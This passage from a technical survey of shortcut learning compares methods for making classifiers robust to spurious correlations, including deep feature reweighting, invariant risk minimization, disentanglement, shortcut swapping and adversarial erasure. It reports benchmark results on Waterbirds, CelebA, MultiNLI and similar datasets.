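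At 95% and 99% agreement, decoding beat the control on all three datasets. A small share of conflicting examples was evidently enough for the networks to learn the core feature, even though they still relied on the shortcut. This is compatible with the extreme simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found, because they tested which features a network used, and the shortcut in their data was perfect.

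### Deep feature reweighting

If the core feature is already in the representation, refitting the final layer should be enough. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), the method that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, does this in five steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the full training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest. Compute the representation z of every example in a held-out set that has group labels, and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
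3. Keep all the held-out examples in the smallest group, and draw a random sample of the same size from every other group.
4. Fit a new final layer to this balanced sample by regularised logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different samples, and average the resulting weights.

For two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1, the fourth step solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right) + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

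The second term sets many weights to exactly zero, so the new layer ignores those features. This matters because the balanced Waterbirds sample has only about 500 pictures, while the representation has 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. On CelebA, averaging three fits also raised the score from about 85% for a single fit to 88.6%.

The penalty strength λ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the validation set, chose the λ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refitted it on the whole set.

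| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | DFR, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Without any group labels in the training set, DFR roughly matches group DRO except on MultiNLI. But the comparison isn't quite even, because DFR fits its final layer to validation examples that group DRO uses only for tuning.

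DFR also takes less compute than group DRO. With the representations already computed, refitting the final layer on 1.2 million images takes minutes on one GPU, whereas tuning group DRO requires training the whole network several times. Retraining more layers on the balanced data made the results worse. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, because a few hundred images are enough to fit one layer but far too few to train a whole network.

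#### Why the retraining data should be new

Taking the balanced sample from the training set instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA and from 70.1% to 58.0% on CivilComments. The network has already fitted its training examples, so its features for the blond men it trained on differ from its features for new blond men. The final layer is therefore fitted to features that differ from those it has to classify at test time.

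Kirichenko and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the minority groups from the network's training data and using them only to refit the final layer. Before refitting, the networks did much worse than those trained with the minority groups, with worst-group accuracies of 21.7% on CelebA and 8.4% on CivilComments. Refitting raised these to 89.0% and 66.5%, well above the results with reused data. On Waterbirds, holding out the minority groups made almost no difference.

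### Retraining with fewer group labels

DFR still needs group labels for the held-out set. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how much of the benefit remains without them:

| Held-out data used for the final layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
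| Balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Selected by disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Balanced by group (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The CivilComments figures cannot be compared with those in the previous table because this version of the dataset has four broad groups instead of sixteen overlapping ones. Class balancing alone nearly matches DFR on two datasets. On Waterbirds, it benefits from the balanced backgrounds in the validation set.

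The third row is *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF). It compares the trained network with a copy saved earlier in training and selects the held-out examples on which their outputs differ most. The worst group is overrepresented among these examples. Only the selected examples, less than 3% of the held-out set, need class labels. Unlike JTT, SELF doesn't assume that the early network relies more on the shortcut than the final one, but it needs a small set with group labels for tuning.

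*Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, trains the network on 80% of the training data and refits the final layer on the other 20%. Each example in the second part has the weight

$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where p̂ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, β corrects for class size, and γ controls how strongly the weights favour mistakes. With γ = 4.4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 has about 34 times the weight of one in the same class with p̂ = 0.9. On Waterbirds, this gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight. The first network can fit its training data completely, because AFR looks for mistakes on data that the network has not seen. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one. Refitting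 takes less than a minute, but AFR also uses group labels for tuning.

#### Is it the retraining or the balance?

LaBonte and colleagues also reported that setting aside 5% of the training data for class-balanced retraining gave worst-group accuracy up to 17 points higher than class-balanced ERM on all the data. This is puzzling because the 5% had the same group imbalance as the rest.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no *neural collapse* on any of the four benchmarks, even in training runs more than three times the usual length. In neural collapse, the features of all training examples in a class converge on one point. They had first suspected that training examples collapse but held-out examples would not, which might make held-out examples better for fitting a final layer.

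They then varied the share of minority examples in both stages. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Much of retraining's apparent gain came from a weak baseline, because oversampling the classes had lowered the ERM networks' worst-group accuracy. In a Georgia Tech master's thesis, *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, Zhang (2025) reaches the same conclusion about group balance and adds that class imbalance strongly affects how well retraining works.

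This weakens the case that retraining on held-out data helps in itself, but not the case for DFR, which explicitly balances the groups. Hill and colleagues also found that when reweighting the classes had damaged CelebA networks, class-balanced retraining could raise their performance to that of the best class-balanced ERM. Most of the damage was therefore in the final layer.

### How much comes from pretraining?

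*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used DFR to compare the features learned by different training methods. On Waterbirds, refitting the final layer raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% but left group DRO's almost unchanged, at 90.6% before and 90.0% after. Across six image and text datasets, no group-robust method improved on ERM's features by more than one or two points. Refitting generally did not improve the best group DRO networks, so group DRO seems to work mainly by finding better weights for much the same features.

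Regularisation had a similar effect. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before final-layer refitting and the highest after it. The strong weight decay that group DRO needs may therefore improve the final layer more than the features.

The choice of pretrained network mattered much more. A standard ImageNet network (ResNet-50) reached 88.2% on Waterbirds when Izmailov and colleagues trained only its final layer on the dataset. A larger network, pretrained on more images, reached 94.0% the same way, and training the whole network on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. Its pretraining data had classes for many of the same bird species. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of whether a method learns better features.

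Kirichenko and colleagues' results without pretraining support this. DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, up from 6.9% for ERM. It reached 85.0% on CelebA, probably because CelebA has far more training images. The 94% on grey backgrounds therefore shows that the network kept its bird features despite the shortcut, but gives little evidence about whether it could have learned them from Waterbirds.

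### Shortcuts that remain after retraining

High worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network ignores the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. Le and colleagues digitally added patches to malignant images to fill the missing group in the validation and test sets.

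| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR found many more of the cancers but misclassified more of the benign lesions that had no patch. The new layer's accuracy on malignant lesions differed by almost 13 points between images with and without patches, which suggests that it did not ignore them. All the patches on malignant images were added digitally, and the new layer may have learned to tell them from real ones, which could explain the gap.

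Le and colleagues also looked at individual features. DFR had given zero weight to 96% of them, including some that responded mainly to patches. But some of the features it kept responded to the patch when an image had one and to the lesion when it didn't. A final layer can't easily separate two signals that share a feature. This evidence comes from a few examples and from maps of where each feature responds, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate.

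Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the problem more directly on Dominoes pictures. They replaced either the core half or the shortcut half of each picture with that half of another picture, and recorded how much the network's output changed. The *core effect percentage* is the core half's share of the total:

$$\text{CEP} = 100 \times \text{average of } \frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{shortcut}}}$$

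The share of the measured effect that did not come from the digit was 69.9% for ERM, 81.6% for DFR and 95.6% for a network trained without the shortcut. Nearly a fifth of the effect therefore still came from the digit after DFR.

Chew and Wang trace this to *global average pooling*. In many image networks, each feature starts as a grid with one value for each region of the picture, and pooling averages the grid into a single number. Within one grid, some regions responded to the core half and others to the shortcut half, but averaging mixed them. Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

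$$h_j = \sum_{r} a_{jr}\,A_{jr}$$

Here A is the value of feature j in region r, and the weight a depends on the picture. Training these weights and the final layer on balanced data raised the core effect percentage to 95.2%. The method also beat DFR across six benchmarks. It should work best when the core feature and the shortcut are in different parts of the picture, as they always are in Dominoes.

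The network may also discard core features before the final layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) selected useful features from every layer and trained a new classifier on them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on a set of skin images, but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The gain on skin images is no larger than the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from late layers, so losing core features early seems to be a minor problem on these datasets.

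In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte and colleagues found that a minority group's features tend to vary more along their main direction than those of the majority group in the same class, even when the classes are balanced. Refitting the final layer can move the boundary between classes, but it cannot reduce this variation in the features.

### Weighting or features?

Kirichenko and colleagues' results on coloured digits can be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost to each fault. On their five-class version of the task, a small network trained without any correlation between colour and label had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%. In the table, the accuracy that DFR recovers is the amount lost to poor weighting of the features, and the remaining gap to 94.5% is roughly the amount lost to poor features.

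| Colour agrees with label | ERM | DFR | Points recovered | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% | 26.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% | 50.8 | 2.9 |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 80.4 | 14.1 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 77.3 | 17.2 |

Up to 95% agreement, nearly all the damage is in the final layer. Beyond that, the features also get worse, although the final layer's weighting of them still accounts for most of the damage. The features account for a larger share when the core feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut, as with cars and trucks, or when the dataset is small and the network has no pretraining.

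ERM's accuracy cannot be used to tell whether a network failed to learn the right features or learned them but did not use them in its final layer. It was 0% both for coloured digits, where DFR recovered most of the lost accuracy, and for cars and trucks, where decoding failed. Refitting the final layer on balanced held-out data takes little compute and can separate the two cases. If worst-group accuracy stays low, and the held-out set is large enough to fit the layer well, the representation has to change.

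## Can several training environments reveal which features are unstable?

Changing the representation requires a way to tell which features to remove. Group labels give this information directly, but data from several environments can also provide it. For example, cows might stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, but look like cows in both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM, a method for finding the features that stay stable across environments. EIIL can use IRM in its last step. IRM doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, but unlike EIIL, it needs a record of which environment each example came from. The usual practice of shuffling all the data together discards this information.

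### One classifier for every environment

Write Φ for the representation, w for the classifier on top of it, and L_e for the average loss in environment e. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} L_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} L_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The condition requires the same classifier to be optimal in every environment. If the representation contains a shortcut whose strength varies across environments, the best classifier also varies and the condition fails.

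For example, suppose the label and two features each take the values +1 and −1, both labels are equally common, and the features err independently. If a feature matches the label in a fraction p of examples, its best weight is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

| Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core: agreement | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Core: best weight | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
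| Shortcut: agreement | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Shortcut: best weight | 0.85 | 2.20 | 1.39 |

In the pooled data the two features predict the label equally well, so ERM gives them equal weight. If the shortcut later agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the resulting classifier would be right in 45% of cases, with ties broken at random, while the core feature alone would still be right in 80%. Only the core feature has the same best weight in both environments.

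Applying group DRO to the environments would not solve this. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the worst environment's loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the losses. In any such mixture of these environments, the shortcut agrees with the label between 70% and 90% of the time, so using it still lowers the loss. Group DRO avoids this problem when its groups separate aligned from conflicting examples, because in some mixtures of those groups the shortcut is useless or reversed.

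### The gradient penalty

The exact problem is hard to solve because each condition contains its own optimisation. Penalising the distance between the shared classifier and each environment's best classifier is a poor substitute. If the representation shrinks the shortcut almost to zero, the best classifier scales it back up, so the penalty jumps at the point where the shortcut disappears.

The practical version, **IRMv1**, treats the whole network f as the representation and multiplies its output by a dummy classifier w, fixed at 1:

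$$\min_{f}\ \sum_e \left[\, L_e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial L_e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\,\right]$$

If scaling all the outputs up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the network is underconfident or overconfident there, and the penalty is positive. Here is the calculation for four rules in the example:

| Weights (core, shortcut) | Loss, both environments | Squared gradients | Total with λ = 100 |
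|---|---|---|---|
| (1.39, 1.39) | 0.75 | 0.0085 | 1.60 |
| (1.39, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1.39) | 1.00 | 0.0384 | 4.84 |
| (0, 0) | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

ERM selects the first rule, while the method with λ = 100 selects the second. The last rule is perfectly invariant but useless, and its higher loss prevents the method from selecting it. With λ below about 30, the method would also select the first rule, so it depends on a well-chosen λ.

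Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on the two-class coloured digits in which a quarter of the labels are wrong. Colour matched the label in 80% of one training environment, 90% of the other and 10% of the test set. Test accuracy was 17.1% for ERM and 66.9% for IRM. A network given only grey digits reached 73.0%, and the best possible accuracy without colour is 75%.

### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines what the IRM objective guarantees with unlimited data. In its model, core features have a fixed relation to the label, while the average values of the unstable features depend on the environment. If the input is a linear function of both kinds of feature, a linear IRM solution is guaranteed to drop the unstable ones only when there are more environments than unstable features.

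IRM can select a classifier that relies on shortcuts, as an example with two shortcuts and two environments shows. Suppose that one shortcut has strength 0.5 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, and the other has strength 1.5 and then 0.5. With equal noise, their sum has strength 2 in both environments. A classifier that uses the sum meets IRM's condition and has a lower loss than one that uses only the core features, so IRM selects it, even though both shortcuts could reverse in a third environment.

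The result for non-linear networks is more damaging. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that returns only the core features for inputs resembling the training environments and all features for other inputs. Its penalty is tiny, and it looks invariant throughout training. In an environment different enough from these, it behaves like ERM, and its accuracy is almost zero if the correlations reverse strongly enough.

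This proves that the objective allows a bad solution, but not that gradient descent would find it. Two environments were evidently enough for the coloured digits, but a low penalty on the training environments does not guarantee how the model will behave in a new one.

### Results on domain benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven image datasets, using 45,900 trained networks. Each dataset has several *domains*, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object, and the networks had to classify images from a domain absent from their training data. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point with any of the three ways of choosing settings.

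Those averages hide a difference between Colored MNIST and the rest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that it is the only one of the seven in which the domain changes how images relate to labels. In the others, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label is right. The table separates the two cases:

| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | Other six, ERM | Other six, IRM |
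|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Data from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 69.0% |

IRM has a large advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST, but only when its settings are tuned on the test domain. Using colour improves accuracy on data like the training data, so tuning on such data selects networks that use colour. On the other six datasets, IRM is slightly worse than ERM however it is tuned.

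David Lopez-Paz, who worked on both IRM and this benchmark, still held in November 2026 that the evidence for IRM over ERM had been limited. He attributes this to how hard the optimisation is and how little information a single label contains (*Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz, 2026).

### Text classifiers with a planted shortcut

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, is much more favourable. Grunenwald and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They kept it frozen and trained only a linear layer on top, with either ERM or IRMv1. The experiment therefore tests whether IRM weights existing features better than ERM does, but not whether it learns better ones.

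The three tasks were to tell helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, sort news articles into four topics, and tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each task, the researchers created a shortcut in three ways:

- **Label-generated feature.** The label determines a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", which they inserted throughout the text. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and a fifth of the training labels were wrong, much as in the worked example.
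- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported this variable in 1% of texts in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection bias.** They inserted nothing, but sampled the texts so that an existing property, such as a review's star rating or a text's length, fitted the label in 70% or 90% of cases.

At test time the shortcut was fully inverted. Each cell gives ERM's accuracy followed by IRM's:

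| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM scored 6.9 to 58.1 points higher across all nine settings. On data like the training data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower because it does not use a cue that still works there.

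The confounding results are less secure than the others. In separate runs used to choose λ, ERM beat IRM under confounding in all 12 combinations of dataset and label noise, at every λ tried. On book reviews, for example, ERM scored between 73.8% and 78.4% there, far above its 50.1% in the main results. With the other two kinds of shortcut, IRM at the chosen λ beat ERM in 23 of 24 combinations. Grunenwald and colleagues also chose λ by accuracy on the inverted data, which a developer would not normally have.

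#### How much the environments must differ

The researchers then varied the gap between the environments. With no gap, the data contain no evidence that the shortcut is unstable, and IRM does no better than ERM. IRM often started to help at a small gap, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. The worked example suggests why small gaps are harder to use. Halving its gap, to 75% and 85%, cuts the penalty on the pooled rule to a quarter, so λ would have to exceed about 120 instead of 30.

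Label noise hurt ERM much more than IRM. On book reviews where the shortcut was a word inserted according to the label, raising the share of wrong labels from zero to 25% reduced ERM's accuracy from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRM's stayed at about 67%. Wrong labels make the review text less predictive of the label but leave the inserted word as predictive as before, so ERM relies on the word more.

#### Gender in biographies

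Grunenwald and colleagues also used the naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in a collection of about 397,000 short biographies. They formed ten pairs of professions, each with one mostly male and one mostly female profession. They resampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other had the more common gender for their profession. They also mislabeled a quarter of the training examples so that gender could rival job-related vocabulary as a predictor of profession. In the test set, everyone had the less common gender for their profession.

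Average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM, and all ten pairs improved. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five with the least similar (58.4% to 85.3%), where the vocabulary separates the professions well. But IRM reached only 47.1% on attorneys and paralegals, still below chance.

#### Actor names in film reviews

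Actor names were a harder test, because a pretrained model already associates them with other things. In 5% of the reviews, the researchers replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman, mostly in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, mostly in negative ones. The name matched this pattern in all of the altered reviews in one environment and in 85% of them in the other.

| Method | Original review | Name fits the review | Name is misleading |
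|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

IRM was much steadier, but its accuracy over all the test reviews averaged 70.4%, compared with ERM's 73.9%. With λ = 10, IRM averaged 74.5%, slightly higher than ERM, but the names still had a large effect.

The classifier at λ = 100 is also less steady than it appears. A misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points but raised it on positive ones by 5.1, because the classifier had started to use the name in reverse for positive reviews. This reversal would raise accuracy on a fully inverted test set, so it could also explain some of the gains in the other experiments.

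### Built and natural environments

The two bodies of evidence are compatible because their environments varied different things. Grunenwald and colleagues built theirs so that only the strength of the shortcut changed, as in Colored MNIST. Most of the domain benchmarks weren't set up to vary a particular shortcut, and their test domains posed other problems that IRM isn't designed to solve, such as recognising a cartoon after training on photographs.

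Earlier work on MultiNLI, which Grunenwald and colleagues review, supports this explanation. IRM helped little when the environments were the dataset's natural genres, but did better when researchers built environments that differed in the strength of a known bias.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a linear model, no amount of data can identify the stable features if the shortcut's relation to the label is the same in every environment. If the relation differs between environments, and the environments expose every unstable direction, the number of examples required is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the shortcut varies. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. On artificial data, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly identified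 from 20% to 100%.

Their results on real images are weaker evidence. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in a "low-diversity" setting to 86% in a "high-diversity" one, but ERM's rose more, from 68% to 84%. The high-diversity setting also removed the correlation that the environments had shared, which would help any method.

Zhou and colleagues suggest checking how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments before using such a method. If it hardly varies, data from a less similar source should help more than extra data from the same environments.

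Building suitable environments is harder when the shortcut is unknown. Grunenwald and colleagues needed to know each person's gender to make it fit the profession in 99% of one environment and 80% of another. Anyone with those labels could use group DRO or rebalancing instead, and the study did not compare IRM with either. IRM is therefore distinctively useful for data from natural sources, such as different hospitals, where nobody has labelled the shortcut but its strength varies.

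## How do disentanglement methods separate the shortcut from the task?

IRM looks for stable features, whereas disentanglement methods try to store the core feature and the shortcut in separate parts of the representation, so that a classifier can use the bird without using the background. Some try to erase the shortcut altogether. But learning this separation requires more than images alone.

### What images alone cannot separate

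Much of the early work on disentanglement used no labels. It usually relied on the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent variables*, and reconstructs the image from them. Training also pushes the latent variables towards a fixed distribution in which they are independent of one another. Researchers hoped that each variable would represent one property of the image, such as an object's size or colour.

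Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this for arbitrary data. For example, suppose that size s and colour c are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution. Define two new variables:

$$u = \frac{s+c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s-c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

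The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal. An image generator could take u and v as its inputs instead of s and c and produce the same collection of images, but changing u alone would change both size and colour. Since the images fit both descriptions equally well, a method that recovers one description will be wrong whenever the other is true. The theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, not just normal ones.

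Unsupervised disentanglement can still succeed in practice, because real images may have some structure that happens to suit a particular network. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem doesn't account for such structure. But anyone who relies on this structure is making an assumption about both the network and the data.

Experiments gave little support for that assumption. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE methods and seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They also found no reliable way to pick out good models without labels. When they chose settings on one dataset and used them on another, the result matched or beat a random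 choice only 59.3% of the time.

#### When the factors are correlated

The factors in those datasets were independent of one another, but a shortcut is by definition correlated with the label, which makes the two harder to separate. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on images in which they had correlated one pair of factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, one latent variable typically encoded the shared trend in size and angle and another encoded deviations from that trend, so neither represented size or angle alone.

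An entanglement score is higher when two factors are harder to separate. At the strongest correlation, size and angle scored 0.38, while the median for the uncorrelated pairs was 0.09. At the weakest correlation, size and angle scored 0.13. The effect was smaller on two other datasets, where the strongest correlation gave scores of 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16.

This happens because a VAE's latent variables are independent. If one variable stood for size and another for angle, the model would generate size and angle independently, including combinations that rarely occur in the data. It would therefore fit the data worse than an entangled model, so training favors entanglement. Träuble and colleagues proved that, under some smoothness conditions, a model with independent latent variables can match correlated data perfectly only if it is entangled.

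A small amount of extra information greatly improved disentanglement. Using 100 labelled images, Träuble and colleagues corrected a trained model, lowering the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect disentanglement, even without labels for which factor had changed. Methods for removing shortcuts also depend on extra information, either labels for the shortcut or an assumption about how it differs from the core feature.

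### Swapping shortcuts between images

Lee and colleagues assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. Their method creates new bias-conflicting examples by combining the core feature of one image with the shortcut of another. It combines them inside the network, so it doesn't need to generate images.

1. Two encoders turn each image into a core vector z_c and a shortcut vector z_s. Joined together, these form z = [z_c; z_s].
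2. Two linear classifiers, C_c and C_s, each receive the whole of z and predict the label.
3. The shortcut classifier trains with generalised cross-entropy, which favours easy examples. The core classifier trains with ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied by the difficulty weight W from Learning from Failure.
4. Each classifier's loss updates only its own encoder.
5. After 10,000 training steps, the method starts shuffling the shortcut vectors among the images in each batch and also trains on the resulting combinations.

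Write z̃_s for a shortcut vector taken from another image, and ỹ for that image's label. The two parts of the loss are

$$L_{\text{dis}} = W\,\text{CE}\big(C_c(z),\,y\big) + \lambda_1\,\text{GCE}\big(C_s(z),\,y\big)$$

$$L_{\text{swap}} = W\,\text{CE}\big(C_c([z_c;\tilde z_s]),\,y\big) + \lambda_2\,\text{GCE}\big(C_s([z_c;\tilde z_s]),\,\tilde y\big)$$

and the total is L_dis + λ₃ L_swap, where the three constants λ set the balance between the terms.

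Suppose that most zeros are red and most fives are blue. Combining the core vector of a red zero with the shortcut vector of a blue five gives the equivalent of a blue zero. The core classifier is trained to output "zero" and the shortcut classifier "five". With ten equally common digits, about nine in ten random swaps pair a digit with another digit's usual colour, so the plentiful bias-aligned images can be used to create many examples that conflict with the bias.

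#### Why variety matters

Showing the existing conflicting images more often would be simpler. Lee and colleagues tested whether that is enough by separately varying how many different conflicting images were available in Colored MNIST and how often they appeared in training. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set.

| Conflicting images available | 1% of each batch | 50% of each batch |
|---|---|---|
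| 1% of the training set | 49.9% | 67.2% |
| 5% of the training set | 78.0% | 83.8% |

The score was 77.97% when the conflicting images were varied but made up only 1% of each batch, and 67.19% when they were less varied but made up half of it. The first figure has a standard deviation of 6 points over three runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The more varied images also scored higher, 36.7% against 33.1%, on **Corrupted CIFAR-10**, a set of small photographs in which each class usually comes with its own kind of corruption, such as frost. These results support the objection that giving a small group extra weight adds no variety to it.

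#### Results of swapping

The next table compares the method with ERM, Learning from Failure and ReBias, an earlier method designed for colour and texture shortcuts. The headings show the percentage of training images that are conflicting.

| Method | Colored MNIST, 0.5% | Colored MNIST, 5% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | BFFHQ, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.2% | 82.2% | 23.1% | 56.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 52.5% | 80.6% | 28.6% | 62.2% |
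| Swapping | 65.2% | 89.7% | 30.0% | 63.9% |
| ReBias | 70.5% | 97.0% | 22.3% | 59.5% |

Swapping did best among methods designed without knowledge of the type of shortcut. ReBias, which uses that knowledge, did better than swapping on Colored MNIST but lost its advantage on BFFHQ, where the shortcut is gender.

The BFFHQ result is weak in absolute terms, since guessing would score 50%. Swapping added just 1.7 points to Learning from Failure.

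Another test casts doubt on whether the method separated age from gender at all. Lee and colleagues checked how well each classifier recognised its own attribute. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, the shortcut classifier identified the colour 98.1% of the time. On BFFHQ, it identified gender only 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. Much of the gain on faces may therefore come from the weighting rather than a clean separation.

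Even on the digits, the separation was incomplete. Replacing each image's shortcut vector with one from another image lowered the core classifier's accuracy from 76.1% to 71.4%, so the classifier still used the shortcut vectors a little.

The delay before swapping also matters. Early in training, the shortcut vector still contains information about the digit, so a swapped example can mix two digits under one label. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, two encoders without swapping scored 74.0%, swapping from the start gave 72.3%, and delayed swapping gave 81.7%. On BFFHQ, the same three versions scored 59.4%, 61.3% and 63.9%, so early swapping did not lower the score there.

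### Erasing the shortcut with an adversary

If the training images have shortcut labels, a second classifier can check whether the representation still contains the shortcut. This classifier, the *adversary*, tries to predict the shortcut from the representation, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. Müller and Berens write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta,\,\psi_1}\ \max_{\psi_2}\ \Big[\,\text{CE}_{\text{label}}(\theta,\psi_1) - \lambda\,\text{CE}_{\text{shortcut}}(\theta,\psi_2)\,\Big]$$

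Here θ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the weights of the encoder, the label classifier and the adversary, respectively. Because of the minus sign, the inner maximisation makes the adversary as accurate as possible. The encoder then changes the representation so that even this adversary does badly.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a simple way to train all three parts together, the *gradient reversal layer*. It sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no weights of its own. On the way forward, it passes the representation on unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient by −λ:

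$$R(z) = z, \qquad \frac{dR}{dz} = -\lambda I$$

With a step size of η, the encoder's update is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}_{\text{label}}}{\partial\theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}_{\text{shortcut}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

The ordinary gradient trains the adversary to predict the shortcut from the encoder's features, while the reversed gradient trains the encoder to make that prediction harder. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) used this technique to learn features that don't reveal which of two data sources an example came from. For shortcuts, the adversary predicts the background or the patient's sex instead of the source.

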